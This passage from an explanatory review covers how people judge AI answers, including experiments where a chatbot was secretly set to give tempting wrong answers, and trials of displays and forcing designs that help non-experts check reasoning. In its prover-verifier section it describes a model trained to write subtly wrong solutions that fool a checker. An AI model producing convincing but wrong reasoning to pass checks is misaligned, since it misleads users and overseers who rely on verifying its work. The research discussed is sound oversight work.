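In their first study, 279 Canadian students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average above 3 (fairly profound). A second study, with 187 online workers, added vague tweets by Deepak Chopra, the author of *Quantum Healing*. The table shows how the ratings correlated with other measures. A negative correlation means people who scored higher on the measure tended to find the sentences less profound.

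| Measure | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test (seven-item version) | −0.33 | Not used |
| Other problems with tempting wrong answers | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Vocabulary | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | Not used | −0.27 |
| Need for cognition | Not used | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Trust in one's own intuition | Not used | +0.30 |

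Vocabulary predicted the ratings about as well as reflection did. *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty* (Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer, 2024) also found that, among 213 adults aged 24 to 78, those with larger vocabularies were less receptive to nonsense. A later analysis, reported in PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, found that receptivity was linked somewhat more strongly to reflection than to verbal or arithmetic skill. Some of the protection against nonsense may come from knowledge, because a reader who knows exactly what the words mean can more easily see that they don't fit together.

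A high rating may not be a mistake. Pennycook and colleagues asked people to think about what each sentence might mean, so a generous reader could have supplied her own meaning. Some people may also rate nonsense highly only because they are ready to call anything profound. In the third study, the 22 of 114 people who gave unusually high ratings to plain statements such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music" also rated the nonsense higher than the others did.

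To distinguish people who rate everything generously from those who judge nonsense poorly, the researchers also had participants rate motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". For each person, they subtracted the average rating of the nonsense from the average rating of the quotations. In the third study, people who did better on problems with tempting wrong answers showed a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.23. In the fourth, which was twice as large, the correlation was 0.10 and could be due to chance, although it was 0.19 among people who hadn't heard of Chopra. Reflective people in that study also rated the quotations slightly lower. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that detecting nonsense takes more than general scepticism, but the evidence that reflective people are less impressed is stronger than the evidence that they are better at telling sense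 from nonsense.

Research on false news raises the same doubt. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* cites signal detection research in which receptivity to nonsense was associated with people's threshold for accepting claims, but not with how well they told true claims from false ones. A newer scale has separate questions for finding sense in nonsense and for recognizing real sense. But *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* used only the questions about nonsense, so its scores can't distinguish poor judgment from a general readiness to see meaning.

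### What a correlation of 0.3 says about one person

Many of the correlations in the table are close to 0.3 in size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Reflection therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance in people's ratings of nonsense (0.3² = 0.09). The rest comes from other factors, including vocabulary, mood and measurement error.

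Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average in reflection, higher than about 84% of people. The best guess is that her receptivity is 0.3 standard deviations below average. The online workers' ratings of the random sentences had a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so her predicted rating would be only 0.23 points below average on the five-point scale. Using her reflection score reduces the prediction's typical error from 0.76 points to 0.73.

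If both measures follow bell curves, the more reflective of two randomly chosen people will be the less receptive to nonsense about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Short tests are noisy, so they tend to understate correlations. A standard correction, using the reliability figures that Pennycook and colleagues report for the students, raises the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.42, or 18% of the variance. The corrected figure is relevant to a theory about reflection, but it doesn't help anyone who has only a person's actual test score. A weak correlation can still be useful for comparing large groups, because individual differences largely average out.

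### Reflection problems with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when people can ask a chatbot for help with problems like the bat and ball. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each person got seven problems, based on versions that Nave and a colleague had reworded to make them less familiar.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. (GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but that matters little here because the researchers chose its answers.)

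People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The table shows how often people in each experiment followed the chatbot after consulting it. The d′ (discrimination) values are calculated from the published rates.

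| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in a laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they counted surrender in 73.2% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

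That figure probably overstates how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone were wrong 54% of the time. Someone who arrived at 10 cents herself and then asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as having surrendered. If people in the first experiment would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, the chatbot's wrong answers added about 26 mistakes per 100 consultations. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than the figure of 80 in 100 for how often people followed its wrong answers.

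The tempting wrong answers also help explain the poor result under time pressure. A hurried person who typed the first number she thought of would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong and disagree when it was right.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers than the control group did and slightly more of its right ones, so they had become both more cautious and better at judging it. This supports the suspicion that people in other experiments look more gullible than they would with something at stake, because those experiments don't pay them for accuracy. But Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. The patient choosing between treatments has a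 much stronger incentive than 20 cents, but nobody tells her after each answer whether the chatbot was right.

None of the experiments showed people the chatbot's answer without an explanation, so they can't show how much the reasoning itself persuaded anyone.

### Which people followed the wrong answers

The reflection problems were the task in these experiments, so Shaw and Nave needed other measures of how people differ. They used questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. (Their introduction says that people with lower "cognitive reflection" surrendered more, but the trait they measured was need for cognition.)

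The analysis pooled cases from the three experiments in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. It compared people who followed the chatbot with people who rejected its answer and found the right one, leaving out those who rejected it but still got the problem wrong. About 79% of the people in this comparison had followed the chatbot. The last column applies each odds ratio to that 79%, which probably exaggerates the differences between groups because the statistical model compares individuals.

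| Trait, one standard deviation above average | Odds of following the wrong answer, multiplied by | Approximate share following it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 | 58% |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 | 63% |
| Trust in AI | 4.36 | 94% |

Trust in AI looks like the strongest predictor, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after working on the problems. Some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot, and those in the third experiment who received feedback knew whether following the chatbot had worked. Intelligence is less likely to have changed during the session.

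Intelligent people had another advantage, because rejecting the chatbot's answer counted as success only if they then solved the problem themselves. They would have solved more problems than other people even without a chatbot. The comparison therefore mixes the ability to judge an AI's answer with the ability to solve the problem alone.

### Do reflective people accept less, or judge better?

The summary "reflective people are harder to fool" could mean several things. Reflective people might accept fewer AI answers, right or wrong. They might also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They might even be able to do this when they know nothing about the subject, which matters most to a non-expert.

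Some evidence suggests that they rely on AI less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The paper also reports a highly significant difference in need for cognition between frequent and infrequent users in the second experiment, but that test seems to count each person several times. Once people had consulted the chatbot, need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether they followed its answer in either experiment. In these experiments, then, need for cognition may have had more effect on whether people consulted the chatbot than on how they treated its answer, so it would be little help to the patient, who has already asked.

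The pooled results suggest that people with a higher need for cognition resist wrong answers better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also states that people with a lower need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI, citing a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. But resisting wrong answers shows better judgment only if people don't reject right ones just as readily. Shaw and Nave's main results don't show separately how often people with high and low scores followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones, so nobody can calculate a d′ for each group from them.

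They do report that people with higher fluid intelligence or a higher need for cognition had a smaller gap in accuracy between problems where the chatbot was right and problems where it was wrong. This doesn't settle the question either, because people who can't judge the chatbot's answers can also have a small gap or none. Someone who never consults it will have no gap, and someone who solves nearly every problem herself will have a small one.

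*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* uses a more suitable task, in which people judged ready-made answers to reflection problems as correct or incorrect instead of producing their own. The study tested whether attributing an answer to an AI system affects how people judge it. If the study also measured need for cognition, the same task could show whether higher scorers reject only the wrong answers or the right ones too.

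Some studies use questions that have no right answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) asked older people about moral dilemmas, including whether it is appropriate to push one person off a footbridge to save several others, and then had them read an AI's argument against their view. In one of two analyses, people with lower cognitive function were more likely to change sides, with the odds roughly 60% lower for someone with an IQ 15 points higher. But changing one's mind about the footbridge dilemma isn't an error, so the result is about persuasion and doesn't show that anyone was misled.

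Almost no research has tested whether reflection protects people without subject knowledge from being misled by AI explanations. Reflection problems can't be used to test this because they contain everything needed to solve them. Frederick notes that catching the mistake in the bat-and-ball problem is practically the same as solving it. If a chatbot explains that $1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents for the ball, anyone who can subtract can check whether the bat would then cost $1 more.

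The meaningless sentences come closer, since no specialist knowledge could make sense of them. But a wrong medical explanation usually means something. The chatbot's claim that equal groups give a fair comparison is clear, relevant and sometimes true, so a reader can't reject it as nonsense. The reader has to know, or think to ask, what else might differ between the groups. Education in another field may not be enough, since many of the people impressed by Eriksson's irrelevant equation had postgraduate degrees.

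Reflection could still help by making the patient stop before she accepts step 4. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found that prompts to reflect can make students less likely to accept wrong advice from ChatGPT, but this doesn't show who is naturally harder to mislead. A reflective patient might also stop at a sound step that she doesn't understand and reject good advice.

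A direct test would measure reflection and subject knowledge separately, then show people right and wrong AI answers with explanations in a field that few of them know. Researchers could check whether reflection predicts d′ among the people who score no better than chance on the knowledge test. They would need about 200 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Each person would also have to judge many answers, because a d′ based on a few is mostly noise.

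## Trials of ways to help non-experts check reasoning

Developers could help people check AI answers by changing how the system displays its reasoning, what people do before they read it, or how the model learns to write it. They could also use debate, arguments for and against an answer, or wording that matches the model's confidence. Any of these methods might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or might only make them more suspicious of all answers.

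### Drawing the steps as a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 American undergraduates ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which of its four to seven steps was wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The other three used interactive displays that split the text into highlighted steps, turned it into simplified computer code, or drew it as a graph.

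The graph shows boxes joined by lines and is read from left to right. Each box holds a number from the problem, an intermediate result or the final answer, and the lines stand for calculations. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In a graph of a correct solution, one branch would lead from 10 tiles to 60 inches to 5 feet, another from 20 tiles to 120 inches to 10 feet, and the two would meet at 50 square feet. If the solution had skipped the conversion to feet, a reader could see two lengths in inches leading straight to an area in square feet.

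The question stays on the left of the screen above a list of its key numbers, and each quantity keeps the same colour wherever it appears. Buttons let the reader move through the steps one at a time.

| Display | Judgments that were right | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
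| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did better than plain text on the first two measures, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The three displays didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and they share the colours and the list of key numbers, so the diagram may not be what caused the improvement.

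A bigger problem with the accuracy figures is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups.

The graph could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. If students with plain text caught 73.5% of the wrong solutions and accepted 73.5% of the right ones, their d′ would be about 1.3. Students with the graph would get their actual score of 85.6% if they caught 90% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 46% of the right ones, and their d′ would be about 1.2. They would get the same score with a d′ of about 2.1 if they caught 85.6% of the wrong solutions and accepted the same share of the right ones.

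Each group judged only about 31 right solutions, one per student, so any estimate of the share it accepted would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between right and wrong solutions. They wanted every student to see all nine kinds of planted error and thought a balanced set of 18 solutions would be too tiring.

The students' success at finding the wrong step is better evidence. A student who merely became suspicious and picked a step at random would be right 14% to 25% of the time. In the first invented case, students flag about 16 more wrong solutions in every 100, so lucky guesses would raise the share of wrong steps found by at most about 4 points. The actual rise was 19 points. The graph probably helped students find mistakes, though it may also have led them to find fault with sound steps.

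A language model drew each graph from a version of the solution that already marked the wrong step. An ordinary chatbot answer has no such mark, and a model that tidies messy reasoning into a diagram might leave out or correct the error that a reader needs to see.

### Organizing long traces

Reasoning traces are often far longer than seven steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into these phases and summarizes each phase. The reader sees the phases either as large blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

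Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as raw text and one in each of two displays. They summarized the model's strategy better with the displays than with the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred a display. One called the raw trace "a book without chapters". Several were surprised by how much of the trace was rechecking. It made up 65% of the steps for an arithmetic problem and 88% for a question about dates.

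Showing the trace as blocks or a timeline helped people understand its layout but didn't help them judge whether its answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of 18 people judged correctly, compared with 17 using the blocks and 16 using the timeline. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement.

The summaries might even make a wrong answer more convincing. In one example, R1 works out that a girl needs $5 more to buy a wallet, then repeats the same sums. In its summary, Gemini writes that R1 "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods" and labels two of the rechecks "Correction", although R1 corrected nothing. Du and colleagues found that a self-check that changes nothing can look just like one that finds an error. Readers can open the original text, but those who see only a label are even less likely to tell the two apart.

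### Committing to an answer first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, before chatbots were in common use. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggested replacements by estimating how much carbohydrate each would remove and how similar it would taste.

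Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first and could then change it, had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions". They found no significant differences between the three and mostly report them together, so the figures below don't show the separate effect of choosing first.

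| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Shown with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on meals the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also did not use some of the AI's correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately.

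If those figures are treated as the rates at which people accepted right suggestions, d′ is about 0.5 with the forcing designs and 0.2 without them. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages and because some people would have picked the right ingredient without the AI. They suggest that the forcing designs made people more cautious and perhaps slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

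Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, though the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, and their trust in it at 3.72 with them and 3.91 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked or trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, but trusting people might follow an AI's mistakes whatever the design.

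The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly helped people with a high need for cognition choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but did not significantly help people with a low need for cognition do so. The two groups had similar gains in finding the ingredient alone, at 21 and 17 points respectively.

Later experiments show that people can over-rely on an AI even after committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. Everyone in Spillner's drop-out study made a prediction first, but those who had no AI experience and were given text explanations usually abandoned a correct prediction when the AI's was wrong. Participants in Chen's hiring study also chose first, and they agreed with the AI most of the time. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so committing first may still have reduced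 overreliance somewhat.

Answering before asking the AI probably helps most when a person's first answer reflects some knowledge. People without AI found the right ingredient far more often than the 10% expected from guessing. The patient could choose a treatment before asking the chatbot, but she would be guessing, so she would have no reason to doubt the chatbot if it disagreed.

### Training a model to be easy to check

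In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change the reasoning itself, using models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. They use "legible" to mean easy to check, which is different from faithful.

The training uses a small model, the verifier, to stand in for a human checker, and a much larger model, the solver, that plays an honest role and a misleading one. It works in rounds:

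1. The researchers take right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers and train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the solver on other problems. In its honest role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In its misleading role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the solver's work in both roles to the verifier's training material and train a new verifier, which should be harder to fool.
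4. They train the solver again from its original starting point, this time against the new verifier.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions, much like the preference models used in RLHF, but the known answer, rather than a rater's choice, determines which solution should score higher.

The solver's reward depends on *V*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solver's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

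- If *V* is above zero and the answer suits the role, the reward is *V*.
- If *V* is above zero and the answer doesn't suit the role, the reward is −*V*.
- If *V* is zero or below, the reward is −1.

The honest solver is meant to give right answers and the misleading solver wrong ones. A solution that scores 0.6 above average gives the honest solver a reward of 0.6 if it is right and -0.6 if it is wrong. An unconvincing solution gets -1 either way, so the honest solver can't do well with right answers that are hard to follow.

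The misleading solver's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about lemonade includes speculation about the seller's relatives and no sensible calculation. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400. The solver divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

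To test the effect on people, the researchers gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each checker saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. Unlike the students with the graph, the checkers couldn't score well by rejecting everything, so a rise in their accuracy is better evidence that they got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

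Checkers became slower and less accurate when the researchers trained a solver only to get right answers. That solver began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. With the honest solver, checkers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the model before either kind of training. The method therefore seems to have preserved people's ability to check solutions, without raising it above its starting level, while the solver became much more accurate.

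The honest solver was still less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how people use the answers. In an invented example, one solver is right 90% of the time, but nobody can check its answers. Another is right 80% of the time, and its readers accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The answers they accept are right 92% of the time, slightly more often than the first solver's, but they reject 22 of every 100 answers, including eight right ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a separate model could avoid the loss by rewriting an accurate solver's work in a form that people can check.

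The evidence on the misleading solver is much weaker. Checkers judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the training can produce either a model that is easy to check or one that misleads people, and developers would have to be sure which one they were releasing.

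In the same pilot, the researchers tested a solver rewarded only for the verifier's score, regardless of whether its answers were right. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, and people became no better at judging the solver's solutions. The method may therefore need known right answers during training, which would limit it to questions that somebody can already answer.

### School problems and real non-experts

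The table compares the four trials.

| Trial | Task | People | Baseline | Result | Better at telling right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, interactive displays | School arithmetic | 125 | Plain text, 73.5% accuracy | 80.6% to 85.6% accuracy | Probably, but suspicion may explain part of the gain |
| Felder and colleagues, organized traces | Arithmetic, reading and a logic puzzle | 18 | Raw trace, 94.4% accuracy | 88.9% and 94.4% accuracy | No sign of it, on easy questions |
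| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs | Carbohydrate in meals | 199 | Suggestion shown immediately, 56% accuracy | 57% accuracy, with less overreliance | Perhaps slightly, with more caution |
| Kirchner and colleagues, honest solver | School arithmetic | 75 | Original model | About as easy to judge, and right more often | Better than with a solver trained only for right answers |

Most participants in these trials knew too much about the questions they judged to count as non-experts. The undergraduates had all taken mathematics beyond high school and could have solved the problems about bathroom tiles without help. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, and compare their students to programmers who review other people's code. But code reviewers know the programming language and could usually have written the code themselves.

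The 45-second limit has a similar weakness. It imitates a reader who is short of time, but a non-expert's main problem is not knowing the subject. A clearer layout helps someone who could find the mistake with more time, but may not help someone who wouldn't recognize it. Kirchner and colleagues also left out four checkers who did no better than chance. That is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it would also remove anyone who tried hard and couldn't follow the solutions.

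A closer test would use the graph with problems like the entrance-exam questions in Palod's study, which most participants couldn't solve, and make half the answers correct.

School problems are also easier to check because the question contains every fact the reader needs. A student can compare the list of key numbers with the steps and notice that one is missing or wrong. If the chatbot drew its five steps as a graph for the patient, she would see 67 and 82 recoveries leading to a recommendation of treatment B. The graph would have no box for how ill the treated patients were, and the same chatbot that left this out would also write the list of key numbers beside the graph.
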